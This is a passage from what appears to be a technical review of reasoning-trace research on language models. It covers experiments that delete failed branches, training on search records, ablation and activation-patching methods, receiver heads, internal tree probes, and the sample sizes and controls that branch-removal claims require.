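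- **Branch kept:** the text up to the end of the failed branch.
- **Branch removed:** the text up to the start of the failed branch.
- **Summary:** the text up to the start of the branch, followed by a short summary of the failed attempt.

They did this for both the first and the last failed branch in each trace, with eight continuations per version, which makes 11,520 in total. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer:

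| Model | Failed branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Feng and colleagues found that removing a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The continuations had no token limit, so the gain didn't come from having more room to finish. They conclude that a failed branch biases what the model writes next, even after the model has backtracked.

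The summaries allow a cleaner comparison, because the original text stops at the same place with or without them. If knowing that an approach had failed helped the model, accuracy should have been higher with a summary of the branch than with the branch simply removed, but it never was. For the first failed branch in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, accuracy was almost seven points lower with the summary, which is some evidence that reading about a failed attempt can do harm. However, the other three differences were only one or two points, and the summaries are off-policy text.

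### How much of the gain comes from undoing bad luck?

The design could produce a gain even if failed branches were no worse than any other text, because the researchers chose traces that had ended in wrong answers and because removing a branch also makes the model restart from an earlier point.

Let V be the model's chance of success before it writes a certain stretch of text, and V′ its chance afterwards. Averaged over everything the model might write, V′ equals V, because V already takes all those possibilities into account. Among traces that ended wrong, however, unlucky stretches are overrepresented, and the average is lower:

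average V′ in failed traces = V − Var(V′) / (1 − V)

Var(V′) is the variance of V′, which measures how much the stretch can change the chance of success.

For example, suppose V is 50 percent, and the next stretch is equally likely to raise the chance of success to 80 percent or lower it to 20 percent. Out of 100 traces, 50 will fail, and 40 of those will contain a stretch that lowered the chance. If the model continues again from the end of the stretch in the 50 failed traces, it succeeds (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 32 percent of the time. Deleting the stretch returns the rate to 50 percent. This gain of 18 points is larger than any in the table, even though writing the stretch makes no difference on average.

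In the 50 traces that ended correctly, the same deletion would lower the success rate from 68 to 50 percent.

Two controls would help separate the effect of failed branches from the effect of restarting earlier. One is to cut an equally long stretch of steps that didn't fail from the same incorrect traces. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain wouldn't be specific to failed branches. The other is to repeat the deletions on correct traces. If failed branches are particularly harmful, removing one should raise accuracy there too, or at least lower it less than an equally long cut elsewhere. The September 2025 version of the paper reports neither control. Li and colleagues cite the paper in their work on ARBOR but don't run the deletion experiment themselves.

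From a rough check of the published figures, it seems unlikely that restarting earlier helps equally wherever the cut falls. In traces with several failed branches, DeepSeek-R1's success rate is 29.42 percent when the trace is cut before the first failed branch, 20.89 percent after it, 23.75 percent before the last one and 9.72 percent after that. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates at the same points are 36.41, 28.05, 27.33 and 16.50 percent. Almost all the loss occurs across the first and last failed branches, and the rates change little between them.

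This still doesn't show that the text of the failed branch causes the harm. Choosing an approach that won't work lowers the chance of success by itself, so we would expect the largest drops at failed branches. Deleting the branch lets the model choose again. The comparison is also imprecise because some traces may have only one failed branch, which then counts as both the first and the last.

An experimenter could delete the failed branch but keep the first step of whatever the model tried next, which would hold that choice fixed. If accuracy still rose, the failed branch's text would be a more likely cause of the original lower accuracy. The existing experiment supports going back to before a failed branch when a trace is known to be wrong. It doesn't establish how much a failed branch harms an ordinary trace, whose outcome isn't yet known.

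A dead end could do harm by drawing the model back to it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) finds that a substantial share of failed traces on AIME 2025 restart from a point the model had already found to be wrong, and that larger models do this less. The analysis covers only failed traces, so it doesn't show whether successful traces do the same.

The ARBOR study found that in the Game of 24, the median correct trace returned twice to dead ends, the parts of the tree from which no solution was possible, while the median incorrect trace returned ten times. However, longer traces have more opportunities to return. Across the study's three tasks, returns accounted for only about 16 percent of the tokens spent in dead ends, and most of the tokens went into exploring them for the first time.

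### Abandoning a branch that could have worked

Some abandoned branches could still have succeeded. Using ARBOR's reachability check, Li and colleagues identify two mistakes that models make with such branches. They call the premature abandonment described earlier "branch abandonment", and they use "false rejection" for cases where the model gives a false reason for ruling out a branch. Branch abandonment occurred in 47 percent of Qwen3-8B's traces and false rejection in 30 percent.

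The next table shows what followed. The token figures cover everything the model wrote between leaving the branch and returning to it, or up to the end of the trace if it never returned. The odds ratios compare traces of the same length on the same task. A ratio of 1 means the mistake made no difference to the odds.

| | Branch abandonment | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of the trace's tokens spent elsewhere | 20.8% | 37.5% |
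| Odds ratio for a wrong answer | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Odds ratio for running out of tokens | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Returned to the branch: ZebraLogic | 42.9% | 21% |
| Returned to the branch: Game of 24 | 70.7% | 18% |
| Returned to the branch: PlanBench | 22.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that both mistakes waste tokens rather than cause wrong answers, because the model usually returns to the branch or finds another route. However, traces with a step that didn't follow from the model's earlier results had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer.

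The token figures overstate the waste because they include work on other branches that led to the answer. They also depend on when the mistake happened. A model that rejects a branch early and never returns to it will have a high figure even if it goes straight to another solution. The researchers say the figures describe what follows a mistake but don't show that the mistake caused it.

The conclusion about correctness is also less certain than the pooled odds ratios suggest. Traces with branch abandonment were significantly more likely to end wrong on PlanBench but less likely to in the Game of 24, and these results largely cancel out when pooled. Reviewers confirmed only about a third of the abandonment flags, and random labeling errors would tend to move an odds ratio toward 1.

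A false rejection should matter most when a puzzle has only one solution. In the coin puzzle, a model that wrongly ruled out B would have no correct answer left. ZebraLogic puzzles also have a single solution, but the study found no significant link between false rejection and wrong answers on them. A link would have been hard to detect, because only 82 of the ZebraLogic traces in the test set ended in a wrong answer, compared with 783 that ran out of tokens.

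The clearest harm from real dead ends may be that they make models run out of tokens. On ZebraLogic, traces that hit the limit used 58 percent of their tokens on steps from which no correct solution was reachable, compared with 25 percent for traces that finished. The gap was smaller on the other two tasks, at 46 versus 32 percent in the Game of 24 and 65 versus 50 percent on PlanBench. These figures exclude steps that ARBOR had flagged as mistakes, which means much of this effort was ordinary exploration that failed.

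### Should models learn from dead ends?

Dead ends could also be useful as training data, since a model trained without them may not learn to recover from them. For Countdown and Sudoku, Qin and colleagues compared a small model trained on a search program's full records with one trained only on the solution paths.

When tested, the model trained on full search records wrote one long search, while the model trained on solution paths made many short, independent attempts and succeeded if any was correct. With equal computation, the model trained on solution paths did better on Countdown, and the model trained on full records did better on Sudoku.

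Most of the short attempts could also fail, so this isn't a comparison between having dead ends and having none. But each attempt was separate, so one failure couldn't affect the next. The approach also relies on a program that can recognize a correct answer, which is easy in these games but not in many other tasks.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the result on Countdown. First, the model trained on full records copied the program's search order, including its inefficiencies, and the program itself solved only 57 percent of the training puzzles. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. Second, the records made the model write out steps it could have worked out internally. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of the records, the model did about as well as the one trained on solution paths.

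In Sudoku, the program solved about 98 percent of the puzzles, so its records set a much higher ceiling, and larger models did better. Sudoku also has a deeper search tree, and a single mistake can spoil a long solution, so going back is more useful than starting again.

Further training on the same Countdown puzzles with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, changed the result. The model trained on full records then solved nearly 70 percent of the test puzzles, more than the program it had learned from, and searched less like that program. The other model became much better on its first attempt, solving just over 40 percent, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped less. Learning from dead ends seems to have given the first model more room to improve, even though it started behind.

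Kim and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. The first used only solution paths, the second used the whole search written as one continuous text, and the third used complete trees. The table shows how often each version succeeded:

| Task | Solution path | Search as one text | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Grid navigation, size seen in training | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
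| Grid navigation, larger grids | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
| ProntoQA (logical deduction) | 99.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Training on dead ends helped greatly in the Game of 24 and grid navigation but made little difference on the other two tasks when the search was one continuous text. The Game of 24 result seems to contradict the one for Countdown, which is almost the same game, probably because the model trained on solution paths had only one attempt in this table, whereas Qin and colleagues let theirs make as many as the computation allowed. Kim and colleagues also combined their solution-path model with a Tree of Thoughts search and counted a success if any of the first 100 final states was correct. It still solved only 32 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues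 also used much smaller training sets, with fewer than 10,000 examples per task compared with 285,000 solution paths for Countdown.

The last two columns bear more directly on whether failed branches interfere with later reasoning. Both models learned from dead ends, but when solving a new problem, the model that wrote one continuous text could see all its earlier failures, while the tree-trained model couldn't see those in unrelated branches. The tree-trained model did better on all five tasks, which is consistent with models being able to learn from failed branches but working better without reading them. However, the two models also searched in a different order and used different formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the failures.

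## What does removing a branch show about the model's internal computation?

If deleting a branch lowers accuracy, the drop alone doesn't show what the branch was doing. At least four explanations fit that result, and researchers need further experiments to tell them apart. To learn about the network itself, they also have to intervene on its internal activity.

### Four explanations for one drop

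Suppose a model is again working on the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. It calculates half the perimeter, 21, and writes Heron's expression for the area, √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6). It then writes that this is awkward, followed by "Wait, there might be an easier way." From there, 80 percent of rollouts reach the correct radius. When an experimenter deletes the Heron attempt but keeps the other sentences, the success rate drops to 60 percent (both percentages are invented).

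The model may have used the branch's content by taking the area, 84, from Heron's expression. An experimenter can test this by changing the expression and predicting the new answer. If the expression becomes √(21 × 9 × 7 × 3), which equals 63, a model that relies on the expression should more often give a radius of 63 / 21 = 3, unless it detects the change.

The model may instead have needed the extra tokens, regardless of their meaning. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer text allows more computation before it answers. To test this, the experimenter can replace the branch with equally long text unrelated to triangles. If success returns to 80 percent, the model didn't need the words of the branch. Nikankin and colleagues replaced single steps with filler, but deleting those steps rarely mattered either, so there was usually no drop for the filler to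 reverse.

The model may also be reacting to text that the edit made unnatural rather than to the missing information, as with off-policy edits in general. With the branch gone, "Wait, there might be an easier way" follows a correct statement about the perimeter, and the text no longer contains a harder way. The experimenter can rewrite the sentence as "Now I need the area" and see whether the drop disappears.

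Finally, the branch may have influenced a later choice without serving as a premise. After finding Heron's formula awkward, the model might usually use the height instead, which works well. With the branch removed, it might choose Heron's formula and make an arithmetic mistake. To test this, the experimenter can add "Let me use the height" to both versions of the trace. If both then succeed equally often, the branch probably helped by leading the model to use the height.

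In the simplest cases, the four experiments would turn out as follows:

| The branch mattered because of | Change the expression | Insert filler | Repair the sentence | Supply the height method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its content | More answers of 3 | 60% | 60% | Gap remains |
| The extra tokens | No increase in 3s | 80% | 60% | Gap remains |
| The unnatural edit | No increase in 3s | Uncertain, as filler is unnatural too | 80% | Gap remains |
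| The choice it led to | No increase in 3s | 60% | 60% | Gap closes |

Real results may be less tidy because several explanations can each account for part of a drop. In the bit-counting trace, the plan to convert to decimal probably belongs in the last row.

### Replacing activations

Researchers study the computation directly by changing the network's activations. They replace the output of a component, such as an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones), while the rest of the network runs as usual.

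The network can't run with a component's output missing, so the experimenter has to replace it with another value. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. Resampled ablation uses its output on another prompt, chosen at random.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the current prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

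Suppose a component's output is 2 when a problem calls for addition and 6 when it calls for multiplication, and both kinds of problem are equally common. The losses below, again invented, measure how far the network's predictions move from the original ones:

| Method | Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 4 | 1.2 |
| Resampled | 2 or 6, at random | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 3.5 | 1.0 |

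Zero ablation does the most damage here because the component never normally outputs zero. Resampling supplies the right value half the time and the opposite one the other half. All four methods remove the same information about the problem, so at least 2.0 of the 3.0 lost under zero ablation comes from the choice of replacement.

The last row is Li and Janson's proposal, optimal ablation. It uses the constant that hurts performance least:

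a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss, and E is the average over prompts. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant, because the average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

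There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation, so most of the damage that the older methods measured was spoofing.

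Li and Janson also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names. This keeps most of the signals consistent, but researchers must design suitable prompt pairs for each task. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation.

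Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every available constant may convey some false information. It can also miss an essential component whose output is the same on every prompt. The best constant is then that same output, so the ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation misses the component for the same reason, while zero ablation could reveal it.

### Backup components

Even when a component's output is replaced with the best constant, the rest of the network can change its behavior in response. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the Mary and John task in 2022, found attention heads in GPT-2-small that copy the correct name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads that normally did little of this copying took over part of it.

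Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer, and a backup head adds nothing. When an experimenter removes the first head, the backup adds 2 points, so the score falls by only 1. As with preemption between branches, the drop is much smaller than the head's contribution to the original run.

The experimenter can measure the original contribution by holding the backup at its normal value while removing the first head. The score then falls by the full 3 points. But the network would never produce this combination of values on its own, so the experiment may introduce the kind of inconsistency that optimal ablation is designed to reduce.

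When a branch is removed from the text, the model can compensate by writing a different argument, and its components can compensate by processing the remaining text differently. An unchanged answer doesn't show which of these happened.

### Why one component can mislead

Some researchers infer what a network is doing from where its attention heads attend. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* how this can fail on a very simple task.

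The task is to continue a string of brackets so that every bracket is properly closed. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" isn't. The valid strings form a set called a Dyck language. A programmer would normally solve the task with a stack, a list that gains an item for each opening bracket and loses the latest item when a bracket closes. The last item on the list determines which closing bracket can come next. If a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, used the same method, we might expect an attention head to focus on the last unmatched opening bracket.

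Wen and colleagues prove that the network doesn't need such a head. They consider a transformer with two layers, whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, it can predict perfectly on strings of any length only if

(e(open) − e(close))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(b₁) − e(b₂)) = 0.

Here e is the vector the first layer produces for a bracket, "open" and "close" are any matching pair, W_K and W_Q are the matrices that determine attention, and b₁ and b₂ are any two closing brackets that could end the string. The equation means that the attention on an opening bracket, relative to the attention on its partner, doesn't depend on which closing bracket comes last, so the contributions of a completed pair can always cancel.

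Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every bracket equal attention. In the string "[()", the round brackets cancel, which leaves the contribution of "[". The next part of the network can use that to predict "]" correctly, even though the attention pattern shows no sign of a stack.

Wen and colleagues trained transformers to at least 97 percent accuracy and found that most didn't develop the stack pattern. Models with better-balanced attention tended to generalize better. A further theorem shows that pruning can make a large random transformer closely approximate any smaller one, so a single component may reveal very little about the algorithm.

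Ablation could also mislead when two parts of an input cancel each other. If an experimenter hides ")" in the string "[()", nothing cancels "(" and the network may wrongly predict another ")". The hidden ")" would look essential, even though a completed pair has no bearing on what comes next. Hiding both round brackets would leave the prediction unchanged. The experimenter would have to hide them separately and together to discover the cancellation.

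The proof covers a small network and an artificial language. Wen and colleagues say it doesn't contradict research that traces a whole circuit, meaning a set of connected components that carries out a task. They object to drawing conclusions from parts of the network studied in isolation.

### Receiver heads

For this reason, evidence from attention patterns in a reasoning model needs an intervention to back it up. Bogdan and colleagues provide one for receiver heads, the attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences.

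The method for finding receiver heads averages each head's attention over all the tokens in each pair of sentences, then calculates how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. A head counts as a receiver head if a few sentences receive far more of its attention than the rest, as measured by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has extreme values.

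The same heads tended to score highly on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. These heads also largely attended to the same sentences. Plans, expressions of doubt and checks received the most attention, while calculations received little. However, the attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated (0.22) with its effect on later sentences under resampling.

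Bogdan and colleagues then removed receiver heads from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads, and ran it 16 times on each of 32 mathematics problems. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer. This matters because the receiver heads in this model are concentrated in the later layers, where removing any head might have a different effect. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. The results for larger numbers were:

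| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

When the researchers removed 512 heads, the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.02). It remained significant when they excluded runs that hadn't produced an answer within the token limit. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were receiver heads, so the researchers had to remove some of the same heads in both conditions.

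Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, while removing control heads in the same layers lowered it by 26.8. Almost three-quarters of the drop would therefore have occurred without targeting receiver heads. The remaining 9.6 points are evidence that receiver heads matter more than the other heads in those layers.

Removing these heads doesn't show that their focus on important sentences is why they matter. To test that, an experimenter could leave the heads in place and block only their attention to those sentences, then compare the result with blocking their attention to other sentences. A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences share attention with more earlier ones, which tends to lower their scores, but they are also closer to the sentences that follow, which tends to raise them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects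 invalidated their results, though their only correction was to exclude nearby sentences.

They suggest that so many heads had to be removed before accuracy fell because a long trace gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for lost components. If so, small effects from removing a few heads are weak evidence that those heads do nothing.

### Is there a tree inside the network?

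A network could search among possibilities without writing them down. The clearest example comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), in which Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs. Each input listed points, called vertices, the one-way connections between them, a start and a goal. The network had to give the next vertex on a path to the goal.

The researchers built the training examples so that simple shortcuts wouldn't work. A network with six layers learned to solve graphs of up to 41 vertices almost perfectly. They then reconstructed its algorithm, one input at a time:

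1. Run the network normally and record its activations and attention.
2. Set each attention weight to zero, and separately to a large value, to find the ones that affect the answer or another important attention weight.
3. Change vertex labels and erase position information to find out what each important attention operation depends on.
4. Connect the operations from the first layer to the last, keeping only those that form an unbroken path to the answer.

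The reconstruction showed that the network processes every vertex in parallel. For each vertex, it stores a set of other vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. Suppose a chain runs from vertex 1 to vertex 9, and each vertex initially stores only its next neighbor. One merge can extend a vertex's reach to two steps, a second to four, and a third to eight, which links vertex 1 to vertex 9. The reach can double at each layer, although the trained networks didn't always merge the largest sets available.

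Saparov and colleagues looked for this algorithm on 2,000 inputs and found that it explained almost all the trained models' answers. As a control, they applied the same procedure to an untrained network, because a flexible enough procedure might find a pattern in any network. They didn't find the algorithm there. They acknowledge that the trained models may also use other methods on some inputs.

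In this search, the network processes dead ends alongside the successful path and then outputs a single vertex. It never abandons a path and returns to an earlier point, so the search doesn't have branches in the sense used for reasoning traces. A reader couldn't recover the search from the output alone.

These networks were tiny and trained for a single task. They could also use the whole input at every position, whereas language models can use only earlier text. Training failed more often as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger didn't fix this. The result shows that a transformer can learn to search internally, but not that large language models do so when they reason.

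Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for signs of a tree in the activations of larger models. They gave each model a small binary tree with randomly labeled nodes and asked it to write the shortest path between two or three nodes. They then trained probes to recover each node's depth in the tree, and the distance in edges between two nodes, from the activations at the nodes in the model's answer.

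Before training the probes, they reduced the activations to the ten directions in which they varied most. The distance probe looks for a projection B such that the length ‖Bxᵢ − Bxⱼ‖ matches the distance between nodes i and j, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their activations. The main version uses five dimensions, and depth adds one more. To remove this six-dimensional subspace, H, from an activation x, they calculate

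x_ablated = x − HHᵀx.

This is zero ablation applied to a few directions instead of a whole component. On the tree task, it reduced accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which activations varied most across the model's reasoning.

They repeated the experiment on GSM8K, with 400 traces from each of two models. A language model decided which earlier steps each step depended on, and the probes measured depth and distance in the resulting graph. The drops below cover only problems that the model originally answered correctly:

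| Subspace removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.75 points | 6.23 points |
| Depth | 3.02 points | 18.36 points |
| Distance | 5.49 points | 33.77 points |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 points | 39.02 points |

The reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had answered 364 of the 400 problems correctly (91 percent). Removing both depth and distance reduced that number by about 16, compared with 10 for random directions. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Removing distance alone lowered the number by about 20, more than removing both, which also suggests that some of the variation is noise.

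The chat model's results are much too large to dismiss in this way. Dawes and colleagues suggest that its computation is more fragile, since random directions also harmed it more and it was less accurate to begin with. They don't conclude that it has a stronger internal tree.

Counting only the problems the model originally solved creates another difficulty, because a disturbance can then only lower the score. On a different task, finding the common ancestor of nodes in a tree, the reasoning model originally solved 33 of 82 problems. Removing the subspace made 16 of those answers wrong but corrected 16 others, so overall accuracy didn't change. Removing random directions made nine wrong and corrected 11. The subspace evidently affected the answers, but the model didn't need it to reach the same accuracy.

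Depth may also be hard to separate from position on GSM8K. If each step depends mainly on the previous one, depth rises steadily through the trace, so a probe could succeed by tracking position instead. Removing random directions doesn't control for this. A better comparison would remove a subspace that predicts a step's position in the text but not its depth.

Dawes and colleagues treat the GSM8K results as exploratory. Even a clear result would show only that the model represents relationships between the steps it writes, not that it searches among alternatives.

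### Can an intervention establish a mechanism?

Good controls can rule out many of these difficulties. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models as they answered short logic problems without written reasoning. For example, a prompt might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and ask for the value of C, which is "true".

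They first used mean ablation on the facts, the definition and the question separately. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the definition in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This might have reflected the order of the prompt, so they repeated the experiment with the definition before the facts. The order across the layers stayed the same in all four models.

They also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. In the example, they changed B to true, which makes C false, and then restored activations from the original prompt one position at a time. If restoring an activation moved the answer back towards "true", that activation carried relevant information. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement strengthens the evidence.

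The opposing view is that interventions alter the mechanism they are meant to measure. A strange value may disrupt the ablated network, or a backup component may do work that it wouldn't do in a normal run. Relatedly, Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that removing a subspace may have an effect because the subspace overlaps with something else the model uses, not because the model uses depth or distance.

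Chen and colleagues could analyze only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly in both versions, so they limit their claims to successful reasoning. When the facts came first, these made up 76.6 percent of pairs for Qwen3-14B but only 35.1 percent for Mistral-7B. When the definition comes before the facts, patching it can't have any effect, because the text up to that point is identical in both runs. A result of zero there doesn't show whether the model uses the definition.

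How strongly an intervention supports a proposed mechanism depends partly on how specific the predicted result is. A fall in accuracy is weak evidence because a network can fail for many reasons. If copying one activation changes the answer to the exact value that activation is thought to represent, general disruption is a much less likely explanation. This test is more demanding when many answers are possible than when the only choices are true and false.

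### Using the text, describing the computation and searching a tree

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ran a test with more possible answers. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. The models wrote out the steps in a fixed format, following examples in the prompt.

Probes could recover the value of A only 17.9 percent of the time before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, but 97.4 percent of the time during the written steps. For B, which takes only one calculation, the rate rose from 50.5 to 100 percent. The pattern was similar in all nine models tested, so the models evidently hadn't worked out the final answer before writing.

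Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from a run on a different problem. In one example, the original answer was 6 and the copied activations came from a problem whose answer was 7, so they checked whether the model now answered 7. The final answer could change when they replaced activations at the written steps, but not at the original problem. The later steps had the most influence.

This is good evidence that the model causally uses what happens at the written steps. However, the activations there include both the words and anything else the network computed at those positions, so patching alone doesn't separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of the extra computation those positions allow. Changing only a written digit would help separate the two.

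A stronger claim is that the text describes the computation. Kudo and colleagues argue that it does for these problems, because each intermediate value becomes easy for probes to recover shortly before the model writes it. The probes also couldn't reliably recover a value that the problem mentioned but the answer didn't require. Both findings support their conclusion, but the problems were simple and the format specified which steps to write. In a longer trace, a model could use a sentence that doesn't describe how it reached the answer. For example, "Wait" might trigger a useful check without stating what had seemed wrong.

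The claim that the network itself searches a tree is a separate one. A model could write a tree of attempts while choosing only one plausible next step at a time, so the search would exist only in the text. A network like the ones Saparov and colleagues trained could instead search internally and write a single path. Its text would be accurate but would leave out the alternatives.

To show that a language model searches internally, researchers would need to find representations of moves it hasn't written and show that changing them affects its choice. With 3, 11, 11 and 12 in the Game of 24, they could look for a representation of how promising 11 / 11 is before the model writes its first move. If increasing that value made the model begin with 11 / 11 instead of 11 + 11, that would be evidence that it compares moves internally. Deleting 11 + 11 from the finished trace can't provide that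 evidence, because it doesn't show whether the model evaluated 11 / 11 from the start or only after the first attempt failed.

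## How many samples and which controls does a branch-removal claim need?

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 50 of 100 rollouts with a branch in place and in 40 of 100 after an experimenter removes it. The branch may have helped, but two sets of 100 rollouts from the same text would differ by ten points or more about one time in six.

### How precise are 100 rollouts?

If n rollouts with the branch succeed at a rate of p₁ and n rollouts without it succeed at a rate of p₂, the 95 percent interval for the difference is approximately

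(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 100 rollouts per condition and rates near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 14 points. In the example, the true effect of removing the branch could plausibly be anywhere from a 24-point loss to a 4-point gain.

Researchers planning an experiment also need to consider its power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. For 80 percent power in a test at the usual 5 percent level, the number of rollouts per condition is

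n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall in success rate from 50 to 40 percent takes about 385 rollouts per condition. A fall to 30 percent takes about 90, and a fall to 45 percent takes about 1,560. Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts per step and calculate that a single comparison of this size can reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 points when the success rate is near 50 percent.

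Claims that a model needs a branch often rest on finding no successes without it. If the true success rate were 3 percent, 100 rollouts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, so 100 failures only rule out rates above roughly 3 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 failures. Only rollouts in which the branch is absent count toward these totals. If the model returns to the branch in 88 of 100 rollouts and the other 12 fail, the true success rate without the branch could be as high as 22 percent.

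### Searching for the important step

Many studies test every step in a trace and report the ones that stand out. If an experimenter tests 50 steps at the 5 percent level and none of them matters, about 2.5 will still appear to matter on average. Requiring stronger evidence for each step reduces these false alarms but takes more rollouts. For example, dividing the 5 percent level by 50 raises the number of rollouts in the earlier calculation from 385 to about 837.

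Searching many steps for the one with the largest effect also exaggerates that effect. With 100 rollouts per condition, the largest of 50 measured differences would average about 18 points even if every true difference were zero. The experimenter can avoid this by using one set of rollouts to choose a step and a fresh set to measure its effect.

Du and colleagues get more from each rollout by pooling neighboring steps. They look for places where the success rate jumps from one level to another, then compare all rollouts from the stretch before the jump with all those from the stretch after it. With 50 rollouts per step, a stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250.

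On simulated traces, the method identified the exact step of a true 20-point jump 73 to 77 percent of the time, and it flagged a step in fewer than four in 10,000 traces where nothing changed. Testing each step separately identified the jump 38 to 42 percent of the time and raised a false alarm in 14 to 25 percent of unchanged traces. A standard correction for multiple tests nearly eliminated those false alarms but reduced detection to 5 percent or less.

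Pooling works less well when the success rate changes gradually. In simulations that spread the change evenly over five steps, pooling wrongly attributed the change to a single step in 81 percent of traces. Du and colleagues found signs of gradual changes in 2 to 13 percent of real traces, depending on the model and the measure.

### Rollouts, traces and problems

Rollouts from one point in one trace can show what a step did there. A claim about a kind of step, such as plans or expressions of doubt, needs evidence from many traces and problems, and extra rollouts from the same trace are a poor substitute.

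*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), which compares training methods, averages the 16 rollouts for each problem before calculating an interval, so a test with 30 problems counts as 30 observations, not 480. Similarly, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) calculates its intervals for AI agents by resampling whole episodes, because commands within an episode aren't independent.

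Treating repeated runs on the same problem as independent can narrow the confidence interval considerably. Bogdan and colleagues measured 64.1 percent accuracy before removing any receiver heads, with a published 95 percent interval of 56.0 to 72.1 percent. Treating all 512 runs (16 on each of 32 problems) as independent would give an interval of about 60 to 68 percent, which is half as wide.

An experimenter with a fixed budget has to choose between more rollouts per trace and more traces. Suppose a step's true effect varies between traces with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the experimenter tests 20 traces with 100 rollouts per condition. The standard error of the average effect is then about 3.7 points. Doubling the rollouts reduces it only to 3.5 points, while doubling the traces reduces it to 2.6.

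### KL divergence is positive even when nothing changes

Counterfactual importance measures effects with KL divergence, which can't be negative. Random differences therefore raise the average over many steps, rather than tending to cancel out as they do with success rates.

For example, suppose the true success rate is 50 percent with or without a step. One set of 100 rollouts happens to contain 55 successes and the other 48. The estimated KL divergence is

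0.55 × ln(0.55/0.48) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.52) ≈ 0.0098,

although the step did nothing. With k possible outcomes and sets of n and m rollouts, the average score when nothing has changed is approximately

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m),

provided that each outcome occurs at least several times. This gives 0.01 for two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, which is the score that a real change of about seven points would produce near 50 percent. With six outcomes, the average rises to 0.05.

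The score rises further if few rollouts remain after the similarity filter. With two possible outcomes, 100 rollouts that keep the step and ten that replace it with something different, the average score is 0.055. Calculations leave fewer different replacements than plans do, so this bias should inflate the scores of calculations more. It therefore doesn't explain why plans ranked higher in Bogdan and colleagues' results, and may have hidden part of the gap.

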